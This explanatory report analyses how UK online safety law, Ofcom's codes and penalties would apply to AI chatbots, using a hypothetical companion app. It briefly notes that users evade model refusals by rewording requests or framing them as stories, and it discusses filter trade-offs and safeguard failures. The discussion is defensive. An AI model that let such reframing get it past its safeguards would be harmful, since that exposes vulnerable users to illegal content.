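Making child abuse images is a crime, so it is legally risky to check whether the app makes them by asking it for some, though that would be the most direct test. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) reported that developers could be criminally liable even if they made the images to test a model's safety.

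Child protection groups have the same difficulty. The IWF found images of known victims on chatbot pages but could not test whether the chatbots had generated them, because such testing was beyond its legal remit.

A provider can do some useful testing without making an illegal image. For example, it can disconnect the image generator and check which written requests its filter blocks. This tests the filter, but not what the generator would produce if a request got through.

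The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows authorised testing under what the government calls the technology testing defence. Hanson (2025) introduced the defence in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* for tests involving child abuse images, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The Secretary of State can permit chosen organisations to run these tests. PublicTechnology gave AI developers and child protection organisations such as the IWF as examples.

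The defence covers only organisations that get permission before testing, so testing in good faith is not enough. The Act's passage did not remove the obstacle by itself, and in May 2026, after it had become law, the IWF still described this kind of testing as outside its remit.

The same Act creates an offence covering tools designed to create child abuse images. It carries up to five years in prison but had not come into force by July 2026. The government says in its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* that the offence targets people who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. There are defences for Ofcom's online safety work and for preventing or investigating crime. Under section 72 of the Act, those defences apply to the tools offence, so a company could not rely on them if charged with the separate crime of making the images.

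Without permission to test, the companion app's provider must rely on complaints, moderation records and outside research. This is a reason to keep the risk rating high, since Ofcom wants providers to err on the side of caution.

### Decisions and records

The safeguards Ofcom recommends depend partly on these ratings and partly on the service's size and features. Some measures in its codes apply to every service, some to services at medium or high risk of one kind of harm, and others only to "multi-risk" services, which are at medium or high risk of at least two. The companion app would count as multi-risk because it has two high ratings.

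A text-only version of the app might not count as multi-risk. If suicide and self-harm were its only serious risk, it would have just one high rating, because Ofcom treats the two as a single kind of illegal harm. Samaritans, the suicide prevention charity, and the Online Safety Act Network raised this problem about smaller services in responding to Ofcom's consultation. Ofcom replied that few services are at risk of only suicide and self-harm, so separating them would bring little benefit and make compliance more complex. That may be true of the services the Act covers now, but companion apps could be an exception if ministers extend it to them.

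The provider must keep a written record of the assessment. Ofcom expects it to include the date, who carried out and approved the work, the risk factors, the evidence, and the reason for each rating. It should also list the safeguards the provider has chosen and any recommended ones it has decided not to use. For the companion app, a useful record would include the test conversations and the version of the model that produced the answers, so that someone could repeat the tests later and compare the results.

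The provider should report the findings to its senior management and name a person responsible for keeping the assessment up to date. Providers of the largest services, in Category 1 and Category 2A, must also publish a summary and send Ofcom a copy of the record.

### What a new model would trigger

Ofcom recommends that providers review their assessments at least every 12 months, although the Act sets no fixed interval. Providers must also update them when Ofcom makes a significant change to a relevant risk profile. The June 2026 changes on self-harm and cyberflashing therefore required providers of covered services to revise their assessments, even if they had not changed their services.

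A provider must assess the effects of any significant change to its service before making it. Ofcom's examples include adding a feature, changing how moderation works and putting a new machine learning model into a recommender system. Replacing the model behind a chatbot is not among these examples, but it would almost certainly count as significant because it can change every answer the service gives.

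Suppose the companion app's provider plans to install a model that writes better, remembers more and draws realistic pictures. Before release, the provider should repeat the 500 conversations about suicide and the 200 requests for scam messages. The risk of fraud might rise from low to medium if the new model wrote convincing scams. The provider would also have to check whether its image filter, tuned to the old model, still worked. Past complaints would be less useful as evidence because they concerned the old model.

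Correcting a typing error in the app's greeting would not need a new assessment. Smaller updates to the model are harder to judge, especially if they happen every few weeks. The provider could sensibly run the same short set of tests before each update and carry out a fuller assessment if the results got noticeably worse. A provider that rents its model from another company would need advance notice of updates or the right to stay on a fixed version, because otherwise the model could change before the provider had assessed it.

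The timing is stricter for an existing service than for a new one. The provider of a new chatbot has three months to complete its first assessment, so the chatbot could be in public use for weeks before the assessment is due. An established provider must assess a significant new feature before launching it.

### How assessments fail

Ofcom's Mark Bunting warned that several large platforms would have to update weak or incomplete risk assessments to reflect newly added priority offences, according to *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law* (Figueiredo, 2025).

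A provider can get the assessment wrong by copying a template. If the companion app's provider used a social network's assessment, it would find sections on friend requests, group chats and viral posts, none of which the app has. It might then rate almost every risk as negligible without considering what text or images the companion itself could generate. Ofcom publishes worked examples but tells providers not to justify their own ratings by comparison with them.

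An assessment can also cover the right subjects and still lack evidence. A provider that writes "Our model has strong safeguards, so the risk of suicide content is low" would need test results or moderation data to support that claim. According to the law firm Wiggin, Ofcom expects a rating and an evidence-based reason for each kind of illegal content. A company that uses its own headings, such as "self-injury" or "scams", has to show how they match the official list.

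The companion app's assessment would also fail if the provider completed it in January, replaced the model in March and did not review the assessment until the following January. An annual review would not be enough, because the provider had to assess the new model before releasing it. From March until the review, the written ratings would describe the app with its old model.

Ofcom may not notice such a failure quickly. Wiggin says that Ofcom asks the services it supervises for their assessment records between 1 May and 31 July, and that these tend to be the services with the most users or the highest risks in their sector. A companion app with 400,000 users might not be among them, but its provider could still be fined if an investigation later found the assessment inadequate.

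## Preventing and removing illegal content

After assessing their risks, providers must act on them. Section 10 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires providers of user-to-user services to prevent people from encountering priority illegal content and to reduce the risk of people using the service for priority offences. They must also minimise how long priority illegal content stays up, take down any illegal content quickly once they know about it, and explain their protections in their terms of service.

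These duties already apply to covered user-to-user services, including platforms where people publish chatbot characters. The companion app from the risk assessment is not subject to them, so the example still assumes that ministers have extended the duties to it and made its answers count as content.

The Act requires a provider's measures to be "proportionate", not to achieve perfect results. What is proportionate depends in particular on the provider's risk assessment and on its size and capacity. The companion app's provider has few resources, but the app is rated high risk for child abuse images and for suicide and self-harm, so small size alone would not justify doing very little.

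### Stopping illegal answers before anyone sees them

The duty to prevent covers only priority illegal content. Under section 59 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, "illegal content" includes material that would be illegal content if it were present on the service. A provider can therefore meet the duty partly by blocking material before it appears.

A chatbot developer can start by removing known child abuse images and terrorist manuals from the training data, so that the model does not learn to reproduce them. This is worth doing but not enough, because an image model trained on lawful pictures of children and lawful adult pornography may be able to combine the two. The companion app's provider rents its text model, so it could only ask the supplier what was in the data.

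Developers also train models to refuse certain requests. This stops many crude attempts, but users can often get round refusals by rewording the request or presenting it as part of a story, so most providers would also need separate filters. A prompt filter checks the user's request before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it.

A prompt filter is particularly useful for images because it can stop the app from making an illegal picture. It would be less useful for suicide content, because in the app's invented tests the danger came from the companion's replies to users in distress. The provider would therefore need to check the replies.

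### The cost of a filter's mistakes

Suppose the app sends 10 million replies a month, of which 1,000 encourage suicide or describe a method. On its strict setting, the output filter catches 95% of the dangerous replies and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones. On its lenient setting, it catches 80% and wrongly blocks 0.05%.

| Setting | Dangerous replies blocked | Dangerous replies missed | Harmless replies blocked |
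|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 950 | 50 | About 50,000 |
| Lenient | 800 | 200 | About 5,000 |
| Strict, with a second check | 931 | 69 | About 5,000 |

Harmless replies outnumber dangerous ones by almost 10,000 to one, so even with an error rate of 0.5%, only about one in 54 replies blocked on the strict setting would be dangerous. The lenient setting blocks 45,000 fewer harmless replies a month but lets through 150 more dangerous ones, any of which could contribute to a death.

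Many of the wrongly blocked replies would be to people who were grieving, describing a past suicide attempt or asking how to help a friend. Cutting these people off with an error message could harm them, so the app should replace a blocked reply with a supportive message and details of a crisis line.

In the last row, a slower model rereads every reply that the strict filter flags, together with the conversation around it. This second model clears 90% of the harmless replies but also 2% of the dangerous ones. The app then blocks about as few harmless replies as it does under the lenient setting, and 131 fewer dangerous replies get through. The second check requires extra computing and causes a short delay for some users.

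Ofcom recommends a similar balancing exercise for hash matching in its *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), a June draft that combines the codes with planned changes. Providers should balance precision (the share of flagged items that are illegal) against recall (the share of illegal items that are flagged). They should review the balance at least every six months and record their reasons. The companion app could use the same method for its own filters, and could reasonably set its image filter more strictly than its text filter, because wrongly blocking a picture usually does the user little harm.

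### Reducing the use of a chatbot for crime

Section 10 also requires a provider to "effectively mitigate and manage" the risk of people using its service to commit or facilitate priority offences. A filter that checks only for illegal text may not reduce this risk. For example, a man could ask a chatbot to write innocent-looking messages in a child's voice, planning to use them for grooming, and each message could pass the filter.

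To spot this, the provider would have to look at behaviour across a conversation. Repeated requests for a child's voice, followed by a question about how to move a chat to another app, are more suspicious than any single message. The provider could refuse such requests, limit what new accounts can do, or ban the user.

Account bans work best when a few people make most of the illegal requests. If 40 accounts had made 1,500 of the companion app's 2,100 blocked requests for child abuse images, banning those accounts might achieve more than another adjustment to the filter. But filters sometimes block lawful requests, so one blocked request is weak evidence against someone. A determined offender may also open another account.

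### Stored chats and shared links

A provider must also have systems designed to minimise the time that priority illegal content is present on its service. It must take down any illegal content "swiftly" once someone reports it or the provider learns of it in another way. Section 10 does not define "swiftly" in hours or days.

Removing a chatbot's answer matters even after the user has read it, because many chatbots store conversations and the user can return to a suicide method or an illegal image weeks later. The companion app also draws on past chats, so it could bring the subject up again. Its provider would need to remove the answer from the chat history and the companion's memory, and delete any picture from its servers.

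If an assistant saves a snapshot of a conversation when the user shares a link to it, deleting the original chat may leave the snapshot online. The provider therefore needs a way to find and disable every link made from that conversation. It cannot delete a picture that someone has already downloaded, but Ofcom's draft makes an exception where taking content down is not technically feasible.

Removing an answer also leaves the model unchanged, so another user could get the same answer. After a serious report, the provider should test whether the model repeats the answer and, if it does, adjust the model or filter. Social networks rarely face this problem, because deleting a post does not leave a system in place that can generate it again.

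### Terms of service

In its terms, the provider must explain how it protects people from illegal content. It must explain separately how it limits the time that terrorism content, child sexual exploitation and abuse content, and other priority illegal content stay up. If it uses proactive technology, such as a filter that looks for illegal content without waiting for a report, it must also explain what kind it is, when it is used and how it works.

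The terms must be clear and accessible, and the provider must consistently apply the protections they promise. The companion app's terms could say that software checks every picture before the user sees it and that staff may read conversations the software flags. They need not list the blocked words, because a list would help people avoid the filter.

### The different duty for search services

Section 27 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* sets a different standard for search services, which Ofcom interprets as including assistants with live web search. The provider must use proportionate systems designed to "minimise the risk" of people encountering priority illegal content in or through search results. For other illegal content, this duty applies only once the provider knows about it.

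Section 27 does not require the provider to take content down, because a search engine usually does not control the websites it finds. An assistant could comply by leaving a terrorist website out of its sources, refusing to summarise it and not displaying the link. Like the risk assessment duty for search services, section 27 does not cover the use of a service for crime.

The two standards may be close in practice, because even the duty to "prevent" requires only proportionate measures. They differ more in what they cover. If ministers copied section 27 for standalone chatbots, they would need to replace the references to search results, or the duty would not cover anything the model wrote itself.

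### Reports, complaints and records

Under section 20, a user-to-user provider must make it easy for users, and for "affected persons" in the UK, to report illegal content. Affected persons include the person a piece of content is about, the parent of a child who uses the service, and an adult helping another adult to use it. A report button beside each answer would serve the companion app's users, but a woman whose photograph someone had altered would need a form she could use without an account.

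Section 21 requires a complaints procedure that is easy to use, including for children, and leads to appropriate action. People can complain about illegal content or about the provider's failure to meet its duties. Users can also challenge a ban or the removal of their content. It is unclear how the right to challenge a removal would work for the companion app, because the user asked for the blocked answer but the model wrote it. Ministers would have to decide whether the answer counted as the user's content for this purpose.

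Section 22 requires the provider to have "particular regard" to users' freedom of expression within the law and to privacy law when choosing safety measures. For a companion app, automated checks on every reply are less intrusive than letting staff browse people's conversations. The provider could restrict human review to flagged passages, hide users' names from reviewers and limit how long it keeps the material.

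Section 23 requires providers to keep written records of the measures they take and to review their compliance regularly. They must also review it as soon as reasonably practicable after a significant change to the service, such as a new model. Ofcom can exempt particular kinds of provider from these duties.

Search services have similar duties in sections 31 to 34. One difference is that people responsible for websites can complain if a search service removes their content from its results or ranks it lower to comply with the illegal content duties.

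### How far the codes suit a chatbot

Following Ofcom's codes counts as compliance, but section 49 lets a provider use other measures if it pays particular regard to free expression and privacy. The provider must record which recommended measures it has not used and how its alternatives meet the duty. Under section 50, departing from a code does not by itself make a provider liable in court, but courts and Ofcom must take relevant parts of the code into account.

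This freedom is useful for chatbots because Ofcom wrote most of the measures for services where people post content for each other. The table compares some measures in Ofcom's June draft with the companion app.

| Measure | Services it applies to | Fit with the companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Name a person accountable for compliance | All | Good |
| Review suspected illegal content and take it down | All | Partial: it works for stored chats, but comes too late for an answer the user has read |
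| Set targets for the speed and accuracy of moderation | Large or multi-risk | Good: the app is multi-risk |
| Track new kinds of illegal content | Large or multi-risk | Good: tests and complaints could supply the evidence |
| Use hash matching for known child abuse images | Some large or high-risk services | Poor: the app is too small, its chats are private and its pictures are new |
| Let users block and mute one another | Some large services | None: users cannot meet |

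Hash matching can recognise similar versions of known illegal material, as Wiggin explains, but a newly generated image usually has no original in the database.

The draft recommends hash matching for services at high risk of child abuse images if they have more than 700,000 monthly UK users or exist for storing and sharing files, and for large services at medium or high risk. The measure applies only to content that people communicate publicly, so it would not cover private conversations on the companion app even if the app were large enough. Hash matching could still help the provider screen photographs that users upload for editing, and help a developer clean its training data.

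### The November 2026 updates

The changes that Ian Murray laid before Parliament on 16 November suit chatbots better. According to Murray, Ofcom now recommends that relevant services use technology to detect previously unidentified child abuse images. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) lists a separate new code for this "unknown content". An image generator needs a tool like a classifier, which judges what a picture shows instead of looking for a match with known images.

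The updates also recommend banning users who "generate, share or upload" child sexual exploitation and abuse content. The word "generate" fits a person who uses a chatbot to make such an image, if the chatbot is part of a covered service.

Other changes would do less to make companion chatbots safer. Removing illegal material from children's recommended feeds would not affect an app without a feed. Stronger age checks meant to keep strangers from contacting children would not stop a chatbot from talking to a child in a sexual way.

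These updates were not in force in early December 2026 and cannot apply before January 2027 because of the time Parliament has to object. Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) announced "strengthened new rules" on the day Murray laid them, which could suggest that they already applied.

Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on using proactive technology against a wider range of harms. The consultation might eventually lead to a measure for dangerous text, which is the more urgent need for a companion app whose main risks include suicide.

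### The 48-hour rule for intimate images

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds a stricter rule for intimate images shared without consent. According to the government's supplementary *Delegated powers memorandum* of 20 March 2026, a user-to-user service that receives a valid report must remove the image, and any content that is "the same, or substantially the same", as soon as reasonably practicable and within 48 hours. The duty is to have proportionate systems designed to achieve this, so one late removal does not automatically prove a breach.

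The report must come from the person in the image or someone acting for them. Whoever makes the report must declare that they meet this requirement and that the content is an illegally shared intimate image. They must also provide contact details and enough information for the provider to find the image. The provider does not have to act if it considers that the image falls outside the definition or that the wrong person made the report. Search services have a matching duty to stop people from encountering the image in search results.

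It is not clear whether the 48-hour rule was in force by 5 December 2026. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law in April, but some of its sections take effect only on a date ministers choose. Osborne Clarke described the new duty in June without establishing when it would start. On 9 September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had "only weeks left" to put in place measures against intimate images and deepfakes. That warning may have concerned hash matching for intimate images, which Ofcom was adding to its codes, rather than the 48-hour rule. Either way, section 10 already required covered services to take down illegal intimate images swiftly.

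The rule would help a woman who found a fake nude of herself in an image generator's public gallery or through a shared chat link. It would not help if a user made the picture on a standalone chatbot and kept it, in which case she would probably not know it existed. Standalone chatbots are outside the duty, and the definition depends on the offence of sharing an intimate image, not the newer offence of creating one.

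AI also makes copies harder to deal with, because a user whose picture has been removed could ask for another of the same woman in a different pose. It is doubtful whether that would be "substantially the same" content, so the provider would do better to block further requests that use her photograph. According to the *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*, ministers must designate a registry to give internet companies information about intimate images shared without consent. This could help services to recognise known pictures, but not newly generated ones.

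### Does the Act require providers to look for illegal content?

Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee on the draft Online Safety Bill and was briefly the minister responsible for it, told the Communications and Digital Committee on 3 November 2026 that section 10 clearly contains a duty to prevent access to illegal content. He said Parliament expected companies to seek out such content instead of waiting for complaints, though it did not expect perfection. According to Collins, Ofcom had told the committee in written evidence that providers had no such proactive obligation.

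The wording of section 10 strongly supports Collins. The Act sets out separate duties to prevent people from encountering priority illegal content and to take content down after an alert. If a provider could always wait for an alert, the first duty would add very little. Collins also contrasted the Act with Canada's Safe Social Media Act, which he said expressly rules out an obligation to scan proactively.

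The lawyers' society SCL reached a similar view before this dispute. Its *Ofcom’s Proactive Technology Measures* (2025) contrasts the Act with the European Union's Digital Services Act, which bans general monitoring obligations. The paper describes such obligations as "just the kind" that the UK's preventive duties envisage.

The position that Collins attributes to Ofcom also has some merit. Section 10 does not mention scanning, and it requires measures in areas such as content moderation only where they are proportionate. It requires providers to describe "any" proactive technology they use, which suggests that some may use none. A small hobby forum with a negligible risk could probably comply by having a volunteer read new posts.

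Ofcom's codes narrow the disagreement, because they recommend hash matching and will soon recommend tools for unknown images. But Sir Jeremy Wright thinks Ofcom has been too cautious about what counts as proportionate. In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act* (2025), he said Ofcom seemed to want substantial evidence that a measure worked before recommending it. He was discussing the duties to protect children, but the same approach would delay measures for chatbots, whose safety tools have a shorter record. Lorna Woods told the Lords committee that the codes concentrate on what the Act specifically mentions, such as systems for taking content down.

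Section 10 is better read as requiring prevention but leaving the method open. Many services, including most chatbots, would still have to look for illegal content. Users rarely report what happens in private conversations, so a provider that relied on reports would prevent almost nothing.

Checking a chatbot's answers raises fewer privacy concerns than scanning messages between two people, because the provider's own system writes the answers. Checking what users type is more intrusive, particularly on a companion app where they confide in the chatbot. A provider could reasonably check every output automatically but examine stored conversations only when it had a specific reason.

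### How can an answer be illegal if a chatbot has no intent?

In written evidence to Parliament, Ofcom said that the duty to protect users from illegal content covers AI-generated content such as deepfakes. Content can therefore fall under the duty whether a person or an AI made it, but many offences also depend on what a person intended, knew or believed.

Section 192 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* sets out how providers must judge whether content is illegal. They must treat it as illegal if they have reasonable grounds to infer that every element of an offence is present, including the mental element, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence would succeed. They do not need the proof that a criminal court would require. For content from a bot, they must consider the state of mind of the person who controls the bot or "may be assumed" to control it.

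When a criminal runs a bot that posts scams, the provider can readily infer that the person behind it intends to defraud people. The provider can also infer intent when a user asks a general chatbot for a scam message, if the user counts as the person controlling the tool and the request reveals the plan. Images of child abuse are easier to identify as illegal, because possessing them can be an offence regardless of any intent attributed to the chatbot.

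The test works badly for the companion's replies about suicide. The user cannot be the one with criminal intent, because the user is the person at risk. The provider controls the companion but presumably does not intend to encourage suicide. On that reading, a reply telling a suicidal user to end their life might not be illegal content, although the same words from a malicious stranger probably would be.

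A lawyer could argue that the provider's knowledge shows intent, but it would be unwise to rely on this argument to protect users. English courts can sometimes infer intent when a person knows that a result is virtually certain. If tests show that about 2% of conversations with distressed users go wrong, the provider can be almost certain that some real users will receive encouragement to die. But the provider could answer that it had trained the companion to do the opposite, and knowing that a safety system sometimes fails is different from wanting it to fail.

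According to an automated summary of a parliamentary hearing by Beyond the Vote, Ofcom will check whether platforms have systematic ways to identify likely offences but will not say in advance how much evidence of intent is enough.

Ministers could solve the problem through regulations under section 216A. The simplest change would be to ignore intent for AI-generated content, but that would cover too much, including fiction. A thriller villain's threat to kill someone can use the same words as a real threat, and intent is one of the things that separates them.

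Under a narrower rule, a chatbot's answer would be illegal if the provider could reasonably infer criminal intent had a person written it in the same conversation. "Do it tonight" would be illegal when a companion chatbot said it to a user who had just described a suicide plan, but not when a character said it in a story. The provider would usually have the whole conversation as evidence, which is often more than a social network has when judging a single post.

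Until ministers change the rule, the most practical solution is for providers to rely on their own terms of service. Ofcom's draft lets a provider judge suspected illegal content against those terms if they already prohibit that type of content. The companion app could ban all encouragement of suicide and remove a dangerous reply without deciding what anyone intended. But a provider that chose not to include such a ban could still argue that the reply was not illegal and that it had no duty to prevent it.

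## How Ofcom investigates, and what penalties it can impose

Ofcom enforces the illegal content duties mainly through civil investigations, which can end in a fine. If a chatbot falls outside the Act, Ofcom cannot penalise its provider for an illegal answer until ministers make regulations. According to Winston Taylor's *Online Safety Regime Extended By Children's Wellbeing And Schools Act* (2026), such regulations were unlikely before 2027.

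Suppose the companion app from the earlier examples adds a public gallery where users post the pictures they make. The gallery makes the app a user-to-user service under the law in force. In March the provider installs a new image model without updating its risk assessment, and by June users have posted sexual images of children in the gallery.

### Opening an investigation

Ofcom might hear about the images from a user, a whistleblower, a charity or the press. It does not have to prove anything before it opens a case, but it cannot pursue every complaint. It weighs the risk of harm, especially to children; whether the conduct is continuing or repeated; whether a case would clarify the law for others; and what resources the case would take (*Online Safety Enforcement Guidance*, 2024).

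The duties concern the app provider's systems. Ofcom might therefore take no action over one image that the provider removed within an hour, but dozens of images that stayed up for weeks would suggest that the systems had failed.

Ofcom can also give a provider time to fix a problem without opening a formal investigation. It did this in 2026 with the file-sharing service Transfer.it, according to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, the law firm Reed Smith's running record of developments. The provider redid its risk assessment and began matching files against known child abuse images, and Ofcom took no further action.

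### Demanding information

Under section 100 of the Act, Ofcom can send a person an information notice requiring them to supply information that Ofcom needs for its online safety work. The app's provider might have to hand over its risk assessment, the date it changed the model, its test results and its complaint records. Section 102(8) requires the recipient to comply with the notice and answer accurately.

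Ofcom can also require a report from an outside expert, called a skilled person, or inspect a company's systems. Linklaters' *The UK's Online Safety Act heats up* (2026) reports that in May Ofcom was exploring remote inspections, which would let it watch moderation systems and age checks in real time. This could show whether a chatbot's filter works as the provider described.

A company that thinks a notice goes too far can ask the High Court to review it. Meta, TikTok and X brought the first big challenge, over February 2026 notices requiring detailed figures on content moderation. X said complying would cost it millions of pounds. On 30 October the court rejected their argument that the demands were disproportionate, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026). An AI company would now find it harder to resist a notice on grounds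 of cost alone.

An information notice is the only tool Ofcom can use on a company whose chatbot is outside the Act. Ofcom can send one to anybody who appears to hold information it needs, so it could question the supplier of the app's image model. It could fine the supplier for ignoring the notice, but not for what the supplier's own chatbot produced, because the Act doesn't cover that chatbot.

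### The provisional notice and the reply

Section 130 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* allows Ofcom to issue a provisional notice of contravention if it has "reasonable grounds for believing" that a provider has broken a duty. The notice must name the duty and give reasons. It may also list the steps Ofcom wants the provider to take. If it proposes a fine, it must state the amount and explain how Ofcom reached it.

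The provider can then reply with arguments and evidence. Reed Smith records a deadline of 20 working days in two cases from September 2026. The app's provider might argue that it tested the new model and merely failed to write up the results, or that it removed the images as soon as it learned of them.

Replying carries little risk, because the final fine normally cannot be higher than the one in the notice. The provider can also settle by admitting the breach and accepting a shorter procedure in return for a discount. It would be wise to consider settling early if its records showed that nobody had assessed the new model.

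Ofcom may name the provider publicly before reaching a final decision. The publicity could harm a small company that relies on app stores and payment firms, even if Ofcom later drops the case.

### The confirmation decision

To issue a confirmation decision under section 132, Ofcom must be "satisfied" that the provider broke the duty, which is a higher standard than having reasonable grounds to believe it did. If the provider's reply changes Ofcom's mind, Ofcom must tell the provider that it will not issue a decision.

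A confirmation decision can impose a fine, require the provider to take steps, do both, or do neither. Any steps must relate to the service in the UK or to its effect on UK users, so Ofcom could not make the provider redesign a companion chatbot for the rest of the world.

A provider's duty to reduce risks depends partly on the risks that its risk assessment identifies, so if the app's provider had done a poor assessment, it might claim that it had no identified risk to reduce. Under section 134, if the investigation reveals a serious risk that the provider has not dealt with, Ofcom can order it to act as though its assessment had identified that risk. The provider chooses the measures but must have them in place by a set date.

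Ofcom can also require a provider to use technology that detects illegal content, such as a classifier for pictures in the gallery. But under section 136, it cannot use a confirmation decision to make a provider scan user-generated content that people have not communicated publicly. Ofcom has said that replies from characters built by users are user-generated content. If so, Ofcom probably cannot use a confirmation decision to make a platform scan those replies in private chats.

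If the provider ignores the required steps, Ofcom can seek an injunction or impose a further fine. Ofcom must publish details of the breach unless they are confidential or unsuitable for publication. After the appeal period, it can also make the provider tell its UK users about the breach, perhaps through a message in the app.

### Appeals

Under section 168 of the Act, the provider can appeal to the Upper Tribunal, a specialist court. As Linklaters explains, the tribunal applies the principles of judicial review instead of deciding the whole case afresh. It considers whether Ofcom understood the law, followed a fair procedure and reached a decision that a reasonable regulator could reach.

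Whether a bot's post counts as user-generated content is largely a question of law, so the tribunal could find on appeal that Ofcom had got it wrong. A provider that argued only that Ofcom had overestimated the danger of its image generator would be less likely to succeed.

### The maximum fine

Schedule 13 to the *Online Safety Act 2023* sets the maximum fine for a provider at £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The 10% figure applies when that revenue is above £180 million.

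| Qualifying worldwide revenue | 10% of revenue | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| £30 million | £3 million | £18 million | 60% |
| £180 million | £18 million | £18 million | 10% |
| £4 billion | £400 million | £400 million | 10% |

The formula can be much harsher for small companies. A start-up with annual revenue of £2 million could in theory be fined nine times that amount, although Ofcom would have to justify the fine as proportionate.

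The 10% limit applies to qualifying worldwide revenue. As CMS explains, Ofcom's definition counts income from every country, but only from the regulated parts of a service. News reports often describe the limit as 10% of global turnover, which is not quite accurate. If an AI company earned £4 billion, with £1 billion from the regulated parts of its assistant and the rest from unrelated services to businesses, its maximum fine would be £100 million, not £400 million.

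The calculation normally uses revenue from the company's most recent complete accounting period. This favours a fast-growing chatbot company, because last year's revenue may be well below this year's. If the company has not yet finished its first accounting period, Ofcom estimates its revenue.

### Setting the actual sum

Ofcom must set a penalty that is appropriate and proportionate to the breach, so the maximum is a poor guide to what a typical provider will pay. It must consider the effects of the breach, the provider's arguments and any steps the provider has taken to remedy the breach.

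Ofcom's penalty guidelines add further factors. Slaughter and May's *How does Ofcom set penalties under the OSA* lists the seriousness and length of the breach, whether it was deliberate or reckless, the harm, any financial gain, and the company's record and cooperation. Ofcom may also impose a higher fine if the breach exposed children to harmful content.

An email showing that a director knew about the images and released the new model anyway would count heavily against the companion app's provider, though it would get credit for closing the gallery on the day it found them. Ofcom could fine the provider separately for the outdated risk assessment and for any failure to answer an information notice.

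Fines have so far been well below the maximum. The largest fine Linklaters knew of in summer 2026 was £1.4 million, less than a tenth of the £18 million that Ofcom can impose on even the smallest company.

#### Daily penalties

Ofcom can add a daily penalty if the confirmation decision requires the provider to comply with a duty and the breach continues after the deadline. The daily penalty runs until the provider complies or until an earlier date Ofcom sets. For example, if Ofcom fined the companion app's provider £200,000 and set a daily penalty of £5,000, complying 40 days late would add another £200,000. The single fine and the daily penalty together cannot exceed the maximum.

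A small daily penalty may not achieve much. Reed Smith reports that Ofcom imposed a penalty of £200 a day, ending no later than 3 November 2026, on a pornography site that had not answered an information notice. Ofcom announced the penalty in early September, so it could not have come to much more than £12,000, compared with the site's main fine of £700,000.

### Fining a whole group

Ofcom can hold other companies in a provider's group, or individuals who control the provider, liable for its breach. This stops a large group from limiting the penalty it could face by putting a risky chatbot in a small subsidiary. If the parent and subsidiary are jointly liable, Schedule 13 bases the maximum penalty on the qualifying worldwide revenue of the whole group. A subsidiary with revenue of £30 million faces a maximum of £18 million if it is liable alone, but if it were jointly liable with its parent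 and the group's qualifying revenue were £4 billion, the maximum would be £400 million.

The rule that a final fine cannot exceed the proposed one applies to a joint fine on companies in a group only if Ofcom issued both the provisional notice and the confirmation decision jointly to the same companies.

Meta has asked the High Court to overturn parts of Ofcom's revenue rules. According to Linklaters, which acts for Meta, the company objects to counting worldwide revenue instead of revenue from UK users, and to calculating it for each provider instead of each service. It also objects to the wider definition of revenue that Ofcom uses for jointly liable groups.

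In *Meta challenges Ofcom's online safety fine maths in UK court*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Ofcom told the court its rules set only the maximum fine, not the amount a company would pay. The court had not ruled by 30 October.

The result of Meta's challenge could greatly change the maximum fines that large AI companies face. If a company had £4 billion of qualifying revenue, £320 million of it from UK users, counting only the UK share would cut its maximum fine from £400 million to £32 million. The argument for counting only UK revenue is probably Meta's weakest, since Parliament put the word "worldwide" in the Act. Alexandros Antoniou, a media law lecturer whom Stanciuc cites, also thought Meta's broadest challenge would be hard to sustain. Schedule 13 lets Ofcom make separate rules for groups, though Meta can still argue that these particular rules go too far.

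### Court orders against other businesses

Section 144 lets Ofcom ask a court for a service restriction order, which requires other businesses to stop supporting or promoting a service. The Act's examples of these businesses include payment firms, advertising networks, search engines and social networks. An order may affect a provider that ignores fines, because the provider may still depend on companies that obey British courts.

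To get a court order, Ofcom must show that the provider has broken a duty and that the breach is continuing. It must usually also show that the provider has defied a confirmation decision or would be likely to defy one. If the case is serious enough, Ofcom can go to court without issuing any notice first. The court must agree that the order is appropriate for preventing harm in the UK and proportionate to the risk.

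The definition of a supporting business covers any service that "facilitates the provision of the regulated service", directly or indirectly. That seems broad enough to include a company that rents a model to a chatbot app, although the Act does not give this example. Cutting off the model would disable a companion app much more effectively than removing its advertising. The order would have to be limited to UK users as far as possible.

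An access restriction order under section 146 goes further and can require internet providers to block a website or app stores to withdraw an app. To get one, Ofcom must show that a service restriction order has failed to prevent significant harm in the UK, or would be unlikely to prevent it. Some users could still get round a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country.

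Courts can make interim versions of both orders when a breach is likely and the danger is too great to wait for proof. A judge might do this if a chatbot were producing child abuse images every day and its provider refused to respond.

Ofcom does not yet use these powers routinely. Linklaters reported that Ofcom was preparing in May 2026 to seek an order against a suicide forum, but the forum's deadline to comply had passed with no public news of an application.

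### Notices about terrorism and child sexual abuse

Section 121 gives Ofcom a separate power to issue a notice requiring a user-to-user or search service to use approved technology against terrorism or CSEA content. Ofcom must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, but it does not need to find a breach of duty first.

On a user-to-user service, a notice about terrorism can cover only public content, while one about CSEA can also cover private content. Ofcom could therefore order the companion app's provider to check private content for child abuse images, which it cannot do through a confirmation decision.

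If a provider disobeys a technology notice, Ofcom can impose a single fine, a daily penalty or both under section 140. It must first give the provider a chance to respond. Ofcom can also seek a court order on the ground of the breach. Its draft guidance, *Technology Notices to deal with terrorism and/or CSEA content* (2024), sets out how it might use these notices. Ofcom consulted on the draft until March 2025.

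### When a breach is a crime

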